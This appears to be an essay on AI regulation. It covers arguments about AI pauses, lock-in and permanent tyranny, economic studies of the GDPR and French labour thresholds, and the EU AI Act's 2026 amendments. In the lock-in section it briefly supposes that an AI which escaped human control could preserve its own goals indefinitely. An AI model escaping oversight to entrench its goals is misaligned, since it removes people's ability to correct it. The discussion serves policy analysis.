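If training a forbidden AI costs $1 billion and a small group can afford $1 million, the cost would have to halve about ten times before the group could train one. Barnett says the price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. At 2.5 years per halving, that would take 25 years. But he also cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computation needed for computer vision about every nine months. If both trends continued, the wait would be less than six years.

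Much of this progress comes from small experiments and published ideas, so stopping it would mean policing what people usually regard as free speech. Countries would also have a strong reason to cheat. Barnett points out that governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, even though a country gains far less from becoming a tax haven than it might from AI.

Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, argues that a global government able to enforce a ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. She also thinks countries are unlikely to agree to a global pause. These claims are compatible, but each makes the other less worrying, since a ban that never starts or soon collapses will not produce a lasting tyranny.

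Hanson made a similar argument in *AI pause regs look risky* in September 2026. He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen roughly tenfold a year, so regulators who began with a few companies and specialised chips would soon have to cover many more organisations and ordinary computers. His figure is for using AI rather than training it, and comes from years when nobody was restricting research.

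*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, suggests restricting AI research through ordinary law, as the United States has already done with some other research. The US government treated cryptography as a military technology until 1996, and a 1951 law lets agencies forbid inventors to publish or use inventions that affect national security. The paper predicts that such laws would work fairly well because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

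These precedents show that a country can restrict research without becoming a police state, although secrecy orders limit speech. But the drafters also note that AI needs far more data than people do to learn the same things, which suggests that much more efficient algorithms are possible. That supports Barnett's worry about small groups.

### Long restraint without dystopia

The research group AI Impacts replied to Barnett and Belrose in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023). It asks readers to imagine telling someone in 1978 that the United States would build no new nuclear plants for 45 years. That person might have predicted a war, an economic collapse or a police state. In fact, regulation made the plants uneconomic, and the rest of society carried on.

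AI Impacts lists other technologies that people have held back with existing institutions, including research on artificially cooling the planet and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It argues that research does not simply move abroad when one country restricts it, because most innovation in an industry happens in a few cities, which other countries find hard to reproduce. Copying a technology that already exists is much easier.

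On this view, the rapid progress in algorithms that Barnett describes would not continue through a long pause, because money and talented people would move to other industries. If better algorithms halved the computation needed only every five years, the small group in the example would have to wait about 17 years instead of six. Governments could also watch the few companies that make advanced chips. But AI Impacts acknowledges that AI is different, because researchers can work remotely and send finished models anywhere.

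Most of AI Impacts' evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years. It reports that Barnett agrees ordinary regulation could delay AI that long, so the two disagree mainly about much longer periods. AI Impacts doubts that a police state would last 1,000 years either, because each generation would have to persuade the next to keep it.

If each 25-year generation has a 90 percent chance of keeping a ban on AI, the ban has an 81 percent chance of lasting 50 years but only a 1.5 percent chance of lasting 1,000. A ban could be permanent only if each generation's chance of ending it fell almost to zero.

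Cheap surveillance could make restrictions on AI permanent. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong version objected that historical cases are a poor guide to a future in which governments can police large areas with autonomous drones. Such drones would help governments enforce a ban and would also make a tyranny harder to overthrow.

AI Impacts' reply is also less reassuring about stagnation than about tyranny. If ordinary regulators can stop a whole field for half a century without a world government, people who want AI's benefits in their lifetimes have more reason to fear regulation.

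Hanson goes further in *This time is always different*, arguing that no committee with the power to delay a change until it seemed good has ever gone on to allow it. This is too strong, since the NIH quickly relaxed its recombinant DNA rules. Barnett counts some pauses as having ended quickly, including those on recombinant DNA and on making viruses more dangerous, and others as having become lasting bans, including those on human cloning and above-ground nuclear tests.

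### Astronomical waste

How much harm a long delay does depends on whether future people count as much as people alive today. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom argued that if they do, even a very long delay does little harm compared with the benefit of a small cut in the risk of extinction. A civilisation that spread through space could last for billions of years, so starting a century late would lose only a tiny fraction of what extinction would.

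Let T be how long that future could last, s the chance of reaching it without a delay, and Δ how much a delay of d years improves that chance. The delay is worthwhile if

(s + Δ) × (T − d) > s × T

If the future would last a billion years and a delay raises the chance of survival from 99 to 100 percent, the delay can last up to 10 million years before its losses outweigh its gains. Bostrom reached a similar figure for each percentage point of risk removed.

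The argument fails if the delay never ends. Bostrom's idea of an existential catastrophe includes anything that permanently and drastically limits the potential of intelligent life from Earth, so a permanent ban on the technology needed to reach that future would qualify. Let q be the chance that a delay becomes permanent, and suppose that the future is then worth almost nothing by comparison. If the delay is otherwise short, it is worthwhile only if

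q < Δ ÷ (s + Δ)

A pause that raised the chance of survival from 80 to 90 percent would be worthwhile unless it had more than an 11 percent chance of becoming permanent. If it raised the chance only to 81 percent, the limit would be about 1.2 percent.

"Permanent" has to mean millions of years here, since a 1,000-year ban would lose only a millionth of the future. The historical cases of 50-year restraint therefore barely affect the argument. They matter much more to people who care mainly about those now alive, most of whom would die before a 50-year ban ended or soon afterwards.

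Barnett rejects several assumptions behind "Astronomical Waste". One is that a delayed civilisation would turn out just as good. He argues that if human values are so fragile that a small mistake in building AI could destroy them, a million years of cultural change could too. Another assumption is that later years count as much as earlier ones. If the future is discounted by just 0.1 percent a year, a century's delay would reduce the future's value by almost 10 percent.

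A 0.1 percent yearly chance that something other than AI destroys civilisation would have the same effect. The blogger Scott Alexander thinks that without AI, there is a more than 50 percent chance that within a century people will be dead or in steep decline. He puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 percent. AI Impacts finds nothing close to a 50 percent risk in his specific worries. It cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 1 in 30 for an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics this century.

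### Lock-in without regulation

A world that never restricts AI could also lose the ability to change course. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, 2025) lists permanent authoritarian rule among the main dangers of the present course, along with loss of control over AI, misuse and war between great powers.

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* explains how AGI could make a regime's values last. Values change partly because people die, their successors disagree with them, and written instructions lose some of their meaning. An AGI need not age, and its owners could copy it or restore an earlier version if its goals drifted. A group that gave AGI systems its values and let them make decisions and enforce the law might therefore rule indefinitely. Earlier dictators depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse to obey. An AI that escaped human control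 could preserve its own goals in the same way.

Competition might prevent any one group from taking over, but Assadi warns that it could lead to a world almost nobody would have chosen. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than foragers, yet farming spread because it supported larger groups, which won the fights over land. Digital minds competing for work could likewise lose any trait that did not help them compete, perhaps even consciousness. If technology stopped advancing, the winning way of life might never change again.

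Assadi thinks humanity could avoid a future shaped by competition through a world government, very strong cooperation between countries, or technology that made defence much easier than attack. So the world government that Belrose fears could also protect people's ability to choose their future. Assadi leaves open whether a future shaped by competition would be bad, and warns that trying to prevent it could create other risks. Hanson is relaxed about such a future because he regards AIs as humanity's descendants and expects them to disagree with people and win.

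### What each outcome would require

| | Permanent restriction | Permanent rule through AI |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Every country with advanced AI agrees to stop | One group gains AI that can do almost all work, including policing |
| Spread | All other countries join, or someone forces them to | Rivals fail to catch up or defend themselves |
| Survival | Each generation keeps the ban although breaking it gets cheaper | The AI keeps its goals, or its owners restore them |
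| Ways out | Repeal, cheating or a change in elite opinion | A technical failure or an equally capable rival |

The UN could not agree on a binding ban even for reproductive cloning, which almost nobody wanted to do, whereas AI companies are spending enormous sums to build systems that can do most human work. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) still cautions against ruling out extraordinary international efforts, since political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world.

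Rivals might stop either a single group's dominance or a ban on AI from spreading. Abiri reports a narrow gap between American and Chinese AI, so a single group would probably struggle to stay ahead, although its lead could widen quickly once AI did most AI research. A single country's refusal to join a ban could be enough to defeat it.

The largest difference between a ban on AI and rule through AI is how long each could last. A ban depends on the support of people, who die and change their minds, and the technology it forbids becomes cheaper to build. Rule through AI could become more secure with time if the AI's owners can keep its goals stable, though nobody has yet shown how. A restriction that lasts for decades therefore seems quite possible, but a permanent one seems less likely than permanent rule through AI.

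A ban could also lead to permanent rule through AI if its enforcers exempted themselves. A government that kept advanced AI to police everyone else could use it to stay in power, and no rival would be able to challenge it. The risk of tyranny may depend more on that exemption than on the ban's official length.

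## Measured effects of regulation on the amount and direction of innovation

Nobody can yet observe a ban that lasts for generations, but economists can measure what ordinary rules do to innovation within a few years. Peltzman's study of medicines projected an earlier trend, but more recent studies usually look for a comparison group that the law does not cover:

effect = change where the law applies − change in the comparison group

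Suppose investors make 100 deals a month in Europe and 100 in the United States, and after a new European law they make 90 and 110. Comparing the two changes gives an estimated effect of −10 − 10, or 20 fewer European deals a month. That estimate is correct if European deals would otherwise have grown as American ones did. But if investors moved ten deals from Europe to the United States, Europe lost only ten and the total did not change.

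### Venture investment after the GDPR

Most of the evidence on digital rules comes from Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It restricts how companies collect and use personal data, and violations can cost them up to 4 percent of their global revenue.

Jia, Jin and Wagman's *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* compared investment in young technology companies in Europe and the United States. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary from the journal's publisher, monthly European deals fell 26.1 percent relative to American ones. The fall was 34 percent for early-stage deals and about 31 percent for companies that work heavily with data. This pattern suggests that the GDPR was at least part of the cause, since a general slump would have been less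 likely to hit data companies especially hard. The results were similar when the researchers compared Europe with the rest of the world outside the United States, so an American boom cannot explain the whole difference.

The study's main weakness is that its data end in April 2019, less than a year after the GDPR took effect. The fall was larger in the first six months than in the next six. Companies were still working out what the law required, and some investors may have only delayed deals until they had. The comparison group is also imperfect. American companies with European users have to obey the GDPR too, which would make the estimated effect too small. Deals that moved to America would make it too large.

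Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, separated the European deals by who led them:

| Lead investor | Change in number of deals | Change in amount invested |
|---|---|---|
| American | −20.6% | −13.2% |
| European | −13.0%, not statistically significant | −4.5%, not statistically significant |

American investors presumably found it harder to judge whether a distant startup complied with European law. They also joined more deals that Europeans led, which partly offset the decline. The estimated 13 percent fall among European investors would matter if it was real, but the data cannot distinguish it from chance, so the figures do not show that local investors kept investing as before.

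Furman cites an early version of the first study as evidence that Europe's AI rules have slowed AI there. The study cannot show that, because its data end two years before the EU proposed the AI Act. European startups also had less money to begin with. Jia and colleagues report that annual venture investment averaged 0.2 percent of GDP in the EU over the past decade and 0.7 percent in the United States.

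### Apps that disappeared and apps that never arrived

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 to find out which products people lost because of the GDPR, which a fall in investment does not show. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, they concluded that the regulation drove out about a third of the available apps and cut the arrival of new ones by 47.2 percent.

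The first figure is doubtful because, as a reply from the University of Oxford (2022) points out, Google was removing outdated apps from its store at the time. In December 2017, Google announced that it would require apps to work with newer versions of its software, and it removed many that developers had not updated. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day in March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps after the law, a similar share to before.

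The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss because it happened in both stores, and Google's clean-up cannot explain the fall at Apple. Google and Apple each received roughly 200,000 new apps a quarter until mid-2017 and about half as many by late 2018. But the decline began before the GDPR took effect. Janßen and colleagues think developers anticipated the law, which is plausible, though a market that was filling up would have produced the same pattern. They had no unaffected group to compare with, because the GDPR covers any app with European users.

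Whether the apps lost to a regulation would have been any good depends on how well developers can predict success. Suppose 200,000 new apps a quarter normally include 10,000 successes, and a law halves the number of new apps. If developers can predict success perfectly, they abandon only apps that would have failed, and all 10,000 successes still appear. If they can't predict it at all, the law eliminates about 5,000 successes.

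Janßen and colleagues found something close to the second case, since the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. From this they estimated that consumers would eventually lose 32 percent of the benefit they get from apps. The estimate comes from a long-run model, but the data cover only about a year and a half after the law took effect. The estimate also leaves out any privacy benefit that users do not notice when choosing an app, although apps did become less intrusive, partly continuing an earlier trend.

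This is the best statistical support for the worry about open-ended development, because it suggests that a rule can remove valuable things without anyone knowing which ones. However, it comes from a market where thousands of people try ideas that cost little to develop. A company that spends a billion dollars training a model has usually tested smaller versions first, so it can probably predict success better than an app developer can.

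### Fixed costs and large firms

Much of the cost of complying with a law does not depend on a company's size. Suppose every company must spend $2 million on lawyers, audits and records:

| Annual revenue | Compliance cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $2 million | 20% |
| $10 billion | $2 million | 0.02% |

The burden is 1,000 times heavier for the small company and might wipe out its profits. The large company would hardly notice it, and might even gain if its smaller competitors closed.

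Regulation can also benefit large firms because customers may trust them more to obey the law. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the outside suppliers that websites use for advertising, videos and visitor statistics. They visited more than 27,000 popular sites throughout 2018 while appearing to browse from France. One week after the GDPR took effect, the sites' use of these suppliers had fallen by 15 percent. Sites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, and market concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent.

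Both changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, except in advertising, where sites still used 6 percent fewer suppliers and the market was 6.3 percent more concentrated. The law may still have had a lasting effect, because the use of such suppliers had been growing for years and might have ended the year higher without the GDPR. Websites may also have relaxed because regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020.

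*European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* (Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues) followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose. Websites with audiences outside Europe cut suppliers too, even though the GDPR did not bind them. This makes those sites a poor comparison group and shows that a law can change behaviour beyond the companies it covers.

Some rules attract investors. Santos, Martins and Soares (2026) compared European cryptocurrency startups with similar firms in California, Hong Kong and Singapore. They found that the EU's cryptocurrency regulation raised quarterly venture funding by 7 to 9 percent, probably because investors valued clear rules in an industry known for fraud. But the youngest companies again did worse than established ones, with gains in late-stage funding and no significant change in early-stage funding.

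### The French rules that begin at 50 employees

Governments can spare small firms the fixed costs of regulation by exempting them. France does this with many of its labour laws, and the results show that exemptions have drawbacks too. A French company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen (2023) studied whether this threshold discourages companies from inventing things that would make them grow.

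"The Impact of Regulation on Innovation" combines tax records with patents for about 182,000 French firms between 1994 and 2007. Larger firms are generally more likely to hold patents, but the share with patents drops just below 50 employees, the size at which many French labor regulations begin to apply. Since firms of that size might differ in other ways, the paper also examines how firms responded when foreign demand for their products rose. Firms usually patented more about two years later, but those with 45 to 49 employees responded much less, apparently because they did not want to grow to 50 employees and face the added regulation.

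Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules act like a 2.6 percent tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7 percent, which would lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent. The drop near the 50-employee threshold is visible in the data, but they calculated the economy-wide figure with a model, assuming that the rules are why patenting rises more slowly with size among firms above the threshold. They did not see the same change among British and American firms, which face no similar jump in regulation at that size. Their estimate leaves out any benefits of the rules, such as safer workplaces or better relations with staff.

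Almost all the lost innovations were minor. The regulation had no significant effect on the top 10 percent of patents by later citations, or on patents whose text was unusually novel. An example shows why. Suppose crossing the threshold costs a firm €300,000. An improvement worth €100,000 is no longer worth making if it requires a 50th employee, but a breakthrough worth €2 million still is. Accounting for the lower value of the lost innovations reduces the estimated loss only slightly, to 5.3 percent, because minor improvements are useful too.

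This finding is reassuring for people who fear that regulation will prevent breakthroughs, but it may not hold for other rules. Aghion and colleagues cite research across several countries in which strict job protection had the opposite effect, reducing radical innovation but not incremental innovation. The French rules also apply regardless of what a company invents. By contrast, the Atomic Energy Commission accepted only "proven reactor concepts", which made novelty itself the obstacle. A rule like that would hinder radical ideas most.

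The American state laws that apply their strictest duties at $500 million in revenue create a similar threshold. An AI company just below it could have a reason to stay there, though probably not for long if its revenue were doubling every year. A compute threshold may be easier to avoid, since a developer can stop training slightly early or use a more efficient method.

### Rules that change what people invent

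A rule can also change the direction of research by making some kinds of invention more profitable and others less so. The French firms near the threshold responded to higher demand with more patents for automation, which let them grow without hiring. After the GDPR, the number of websites using privacy-compliance suppliers more than doubled.

In 1995 the management scholars Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules can make companies more innovative. Economists now distinguish a weak version of this Porter hypothesis, that such rules encourage some innovation, from a strong version, that the innovation more than covers the cost of complying.

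The weak version has reasonable support. In 1997 Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found that American industries spent more on research after their pollution-control costs rose, but did not obtain more patents. Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre later compared companies in the EU's carbon market with similar companies outside it. They found that the market increased low-carbon patents among the companies it covered by as much as 10 percent, without reducing their other patents. Since most low-carbon inventors were outside the market, the increase for Europe as a whole was only about 1 percent. The strong version is much more doubtful, because it implies that companies ignore profitable inventions until a regulator forces them to look.

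The design of a rule affects what people invent. Before 1990, American law required new coal plants to install scrubbers that removed 90 percent of their sulphur dioxide. The economist David Popp found that inventors made scrubbers cheaper to run but did not make them remove more pollution, since power companies would have earned nothing by removing more. Congress then created a market in permits to pollute, so every extra tonne removed was worth money. There were fewer scrubber patents after that, but the new ones made scrubbers more effective.

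An AI law that only requires a safety report gives companies a reason to get better at writing reports, while one that rewards a measured reduction in danger gives them a reason to find ways to make AI safer. The second kind of law is harder to write for AI than for coal plants, because sulphur dioxide is much easier to measure than a model's tendency to deceive.

The Porter hypothesis does not fully answer people who want development to stay open-ended, because it accepts that rules steer research. Aghion and other colleagues found in 2016 that carmakers facing higher fuel prices patented more clean technology and less combustion-engine technology. They also found that carmakers tended to continue the kind of research they had done before. The effects of a rule, good or bad, could therefore last for years, and a badly chosen rule could keep talented people working on the wrong problem even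 after lawmakers had repealed it.

### Early studies of AI laws

Researchers have only begun to measure the effects of AI laws. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, by Tomić and Dragičević, analyzes 4.7 million patent applications from before and after the GDPR, the European Green Deal and the AI Act. Patent data suit the two older policies better, because the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and patent offices usually don't publish an application until 18 months after filing.

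Early research on AI in medicine looked for effects of the Act's announcement. Most of the data showed no lasting, statistically significant change in outcomes such as device approvals and new patents. This is some evidence against a sudden collapse, but companies had little reason to change their products years before they had to comply.

Choosing the date from which to measure a law's effects is a serious problem for all such studies. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) examines a published index of AI hiring whose median across 27 countries was negative from 2021 to 2023 and strongly positive in the next two years. The EU proposed the Act in 2021 and adopted it in 2024, so a before-and-after comparison using an index like this could suggest that proposing the Act harmed AI hiring and adopting it helped. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 also changed AI investment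 everywhere, independently of the Act.

Neither investment totals nor surveys of firms under the EU's AI Act can show what would have happened without the law. The European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025) reports that AI's share of European venture capital has risen to 27 percent, while its share worldwide was nearly 50 percent in the first half of 2025. Supporters of the Act can cite the rise as evidence for their view, and critics can cite the gap.

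### Innovations nobody attempted

A statistical study can count a lost innovation only if it leaves some trace. Products that someone finished and then withheld are the easiest to count. In a survey of 650 German app developers by Janßen and colleagues, one in eleven said they had chosen not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had left the business, so the true share could be higher.

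Ideas that people abandon before building anything show up in the data only as a lower total. Janßen and colleagues estimated the value of the missing apps by assuming that they would have resembled the ones that appeared before the law. This is reasonable for games and weather apps, because there are so many of them, but it does not work for a form of AI that nobody has imagined, since there is nothing similar to compare it with. Economists therefore have to either invent a number for such losses or leave them out, which treats them as zero.

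Rules can also lead people to try things they otherwise wouldn't have. Without the carbon market, some low-carbon inventions might not exist, and nobody would know they were missing. Anyone who allows for unknown losses when assessing regulation should therefore also allow for unknown gains.

Prevented harms are even harder to see, particularly rare ones. Suppose a law halves the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 2 to 1 percent. The chance of getting through five years without one rises from about 90 to 95 percent. A researcher who looks back after five years will most likely find no catastrophe with or without the law, but will find compliance costs for every year it was in force. A study of this kind would make a very valuable law appear to have costs and no benefits.

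### From apps to a few AI developers

The studies of apps and French firms work because they cover so many apps and firms. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI, and any large market's rules probably affect them all, so researchers have no good comparison group. Industry-wide figures do not help much, because a few deals dominate them. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* puts very large deals at about 73 percent of the value of global AI investment. A law could therefore ruin hundreds of small startups and hardly change total investment. Researchers could also mistake the effect of one postponed deal for the effect of a law.

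The costs are different too. A frontier developer with $10 billion in annual revenue can easily afford the $2 million in the earlier example, but delay could cost it much more. If an approval rule held up a tenth of its revenue for one month, the company would lose about $83 million, or roughly 40 times the compliance cost. The GDPR did not require companies to get a regulator's approval before launching an ordinary app, so its effects are little help in estimating the cost of such a rule. The GDPR studies are more relevant to small companies that build products with AI, which, like the app developers, have tight budgets and depend on outside investors.

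## What the European Union's AI Act shows so far

The EU's AI Act offers a more direct test than the GDPR because lawmakers wrote it for AI, but the test is incomplete because the Act's duties start in stages. The Act became law on 1 August 2024, and many of its most demanding duties will not begin until December 2027.

### Uses and models

The Act regulates most AI according to its use. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. High-risk uses are legal, but sellers must manage the system's risks, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and check the system against the Act's requirements before selling it. White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules* describes two kinds of high-risk system: safety components of regulated products, and stand-alone systems used in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement.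 Some other uses carry only transparency duties, such as telling people when they are talking to a chatbot, and uses such as spam filtering carry almost no new duties.

General-purpose models have no single use, so the Act sets separate rules for them. Their developers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act identifies partly by a compute threshold, must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists risks that include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

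The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are closer to disclosure and auditing than to licensing, because developers don't need the Commission's permission to release a model. Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. According to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, but Meta did not.

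### A draft written before ChatGPT

The Commission's April 2021 draft had no chapter on general-purpose models. It set duties according to a system's intended purpose, which works for software that ranks job applicants but not for a model that can also write poems and explain chemistry. An employer using such a model for hiring would have had a high-risk system, while the company that trained the model could have said it had no particular purpose in mind.

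National governments noticed the gap and began discussing general-purpose systems in late 2021, before most of the public had heard of them. In December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the governments agreed on a position that would extend some of the duties for high-risk systems to general-purpose ones. The European Parliament added its own duties for "foundation models" in June 2023. France, Germany and Italy then argued for codes of conduct instead. The compromise reached in December 2023 put light duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones on the most powerful.

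This history partly supports the claim that early laws are poorly targeted. The Commission spent years preparing its draft but left out general-purpose AI, which would soon dominate the subject. If the EU had passed the draft within 18 months, the omission would have become law, but the slower process gave legislators time to correct it. Most of what the draft did cover also remains relevant. An unfair hiring system can harm applicants whether or not it contains a language model.

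*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that European rules are overcautious about models leaking personal data, probably because lawmakers rushed to include generative AI in the AI Act. It warns that the resulting precautions could make models less accurate and more expensive to train.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

On 19 November 2025, little more than a year after the Act became law, the Commission proposed amending it. Negotiators agreed on the changes on 7 May 2026. Parliament adopted them on 16 June (European Parliament, 2026), and the Council, which represents national governments, followed on 29 June. The Official Journal published them on 24 July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026). According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties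 for stand-alone high-risk systems would have begun.

| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First bans | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
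| Ban on tools that make sexual images of real people | None | 2 December 2026 |

The official reason for the delay, according to Parliament's announcement in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, was that companies still lacked the technical standards and other support they needed. For example, the Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate and robust but leaves European standards bodies to work out how to measure this. A company that follows an approved standard can presume it meets the corresponding requirement. Without an approved standard, it must interpret the law itself and hope regulators agree. The standards bodies had missed their original deadline of April 2025.

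Most national governments were late too. They had until August 2025 to tell the Commission who their main contact point for enforcement was, but only eight of the 27 member states had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The amendment relaxed the Act's scope as well as its dates. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that machinery no longer falls directly under the Act, and that the Commission can limit the Act's application where rules for products such as toys and medical devices already contain similar requirements.

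But lawmakers also made the Act stricter. They banned AI systems that produce intimate images of real people without their explicit consent, or that produce child sexual abuse material. The 2024 Act had not specifically prohibited either. Lawmakers had set some duties too early while overlooking harmful tools that hardly anyone would defend.

### A rescue or a successful revision

People who think the Act came too early can see the amendment as a rescue, because lawmakers had set a compliance deadline before anyone had written down how to comply. The University of Exeter's *EU’s AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* reports on research that calls the Act a "rigidity trap", meaning that it is hard to change because passing it took so much political effort. The research also calls the recent changes a "partial retreat". The Omnibus amends the Act and leaves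 most of it in place, so the university is wrong to say that a new law has "replaced" it.

Supporters can reply that the EU found a problem and corrected it before the duties took effect. The amendment took about eight months from proposal to law, while the original Act took more than three years. American nuclear regulators, by contrast, kept ALARA for decades. Staged deadlines also gave the EU time to consult companies, which the Commission says it did through a public consultation, a panel of small businesses and a "reality check" with those affected.

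The rescue reading seems right about the original dates, but lawmakers amended the Act quickly, which is evidence against the premise that such mistakes are hard to reverse. The evidence would be stronger if they had rewritten duties that were already in force. Postponing a deadline is also easier than abolishing an agency, and the entrenchment that Dickinson and Frazier warn about had hardly begun, because few companies had built a business around the high-risk duties by 2026.

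The change came so late that companies could not be certain of the new dates until a few days before the old deadline. Companies lost nothing by ignoring the August 2026 deadline, and those that had prepared for it had spent money more than a year early. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), written while the delay was still a proposal, warned that announcing strict rules and then postponing them would damage the EU's credibility. Companies may now take the December 2027 deadline less seriously.

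The Commission originally proposed something close to the "sunrise" clauses that Dickinson and Frazier recommend. High-risk duties would have started some months after the Commission confirmed that the standards were ready, with final deadlines in case they never were. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. This gives companies more certainty, but if the standards are late again, the EU will have to either pass another amendment or enforce duties that companies still don't know how to meet.

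### Models and features that reached Europe late

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* provides the best evidence on whether European rules keep AI products out of Europe. It compares the European and US availability of 375 language models released by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and uses public sources to judge the reason for each delay.

| | EU | UK |
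|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | about 26% | about 15% |
| Longest delay in getting the top-ranked model | 71 days, web app only | None |

The researchers found 68 cases of delay or non-release across the two markets and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the usual problem, especially where companies had trained models on personal data. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or blocked any model.

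Markeviciute (2026) overstates the finding in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* by attributing the whole 11 percent to data protection rules. Some delays had other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or weak support for European languages.

The British figures help separate the Act's effects from those of privacy law. The UK kept a data protection law much like the GDPR and has no equivalent of the AI Act, yet companies still delayed or withheld 7 percent of releases there. The EU's rate was four percentage points higher, which GovAI attributes to stricter enforcement of privacy law and slower guidance on how it applies to language models, rather than to the Act.

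The timing of the delays supports the same conclusion. The 71-day delay of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus came in spring 2024, before the AI Act became law. Delays generally became rarer over the period. GovAI found no publicly released model that companies delayed or withheld from Europe in the first five months of 2026, even though the Act's duties for general-purpose models already applied. The data end before the Commission could fine companies for breaking those duties, so they cannot show how companies respond to enforcement.

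Europeans did lose access to Fable shortly afterwards, because the American government's order that June applied worldwide, as CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) notes. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now be a greater obstacle than European regulation.

GovAI's count covers models, so it misses many product features. Apple initially kept its Apple Intelligence features out of the EU and, according to CEPA, blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest technology companies to let rival services work with their products. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) listed a different law for each of three companies with delayed products: the Digital Markets Act for Apple, the AI Act for OpenAI and the GDPR for Meta.

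Companies have reasons to exaggerate when they blame a law. Apple wanted the EU to relax its competition rules, and European customers who miss a feature may pressure politicians. None of the AI Act's duties had taken effect when Taylor Wessing wrote about OpenAI in November 2024, so the Act could not yet have required OpenAI to delay, though it could have made the company cautious.

### A survey of small technology companies

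The most detailed survey of the burden on developers comes from The App Association, a trade group that lobbies for small developers and has received much of its funding from Apple. It paid the polling company TechnoMetrica to survey more than 1,000 small technology firms in the EU, the UK and the United States. Among developers in the EU and UK, 58 percent said regulation had delayed their launches, and more than a third had removed or downgraded features to comply.

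*Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025) presents the results as effects of Europe's AI regulations. But the survey combines EU firms with British ones, which have no AI Act at home, and the trade group also blames privacy and competition law. Even in the United States, 44 percent of developers reported delays from regulation. The gap of 14 percentage points between the two regions reflects all the differences between them, including how readily people report problems in surveys.

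The App Association also estimates that delays cost the average European firm between $109,000 and $375,000 a year. Most of this is money that firms could have saved with AI models they did not yet have. For a delay of a year, the calculation is

$1.75 million in operating costs × 0.1785 = about $312,000

The 0.1785 combines four shares: the firms that save money with AI (85 percent), the firms that face delays (60 percent), the savings that depend on the delayed models (50 percent) and the losses that firms cannot avoid by other means (70 percent). The calculation leaves out how much AI saves. European firms in the survey that saved money reported a median reduction in costs of 8.9 percent, so the estimate should be

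$1.75 million × 0.1785 × 0.089 = about $28,000

With this correction, the total falls to between $38,000 and $90,000. The rest is lost revenue, estimated by assuming that firms losing clients lose 5 to 10 percent of their revenue. A small firm would still notice such a loss, but the survey cannot show how much of it comes from the AI Act. The high-risk duties had not begun when the group published its results in October 2025.

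The Commission's 2021 forecast was much lower. It expected companies to spend €6,000 to €7,000 making a typical €170,000 high-risk system comply, plus €3,000 to €7,500 verifying compliance. The Commission also had an interest in the answer, because it was defending its own proposal. Nobody can check the forecast against real spending until the duties apply.

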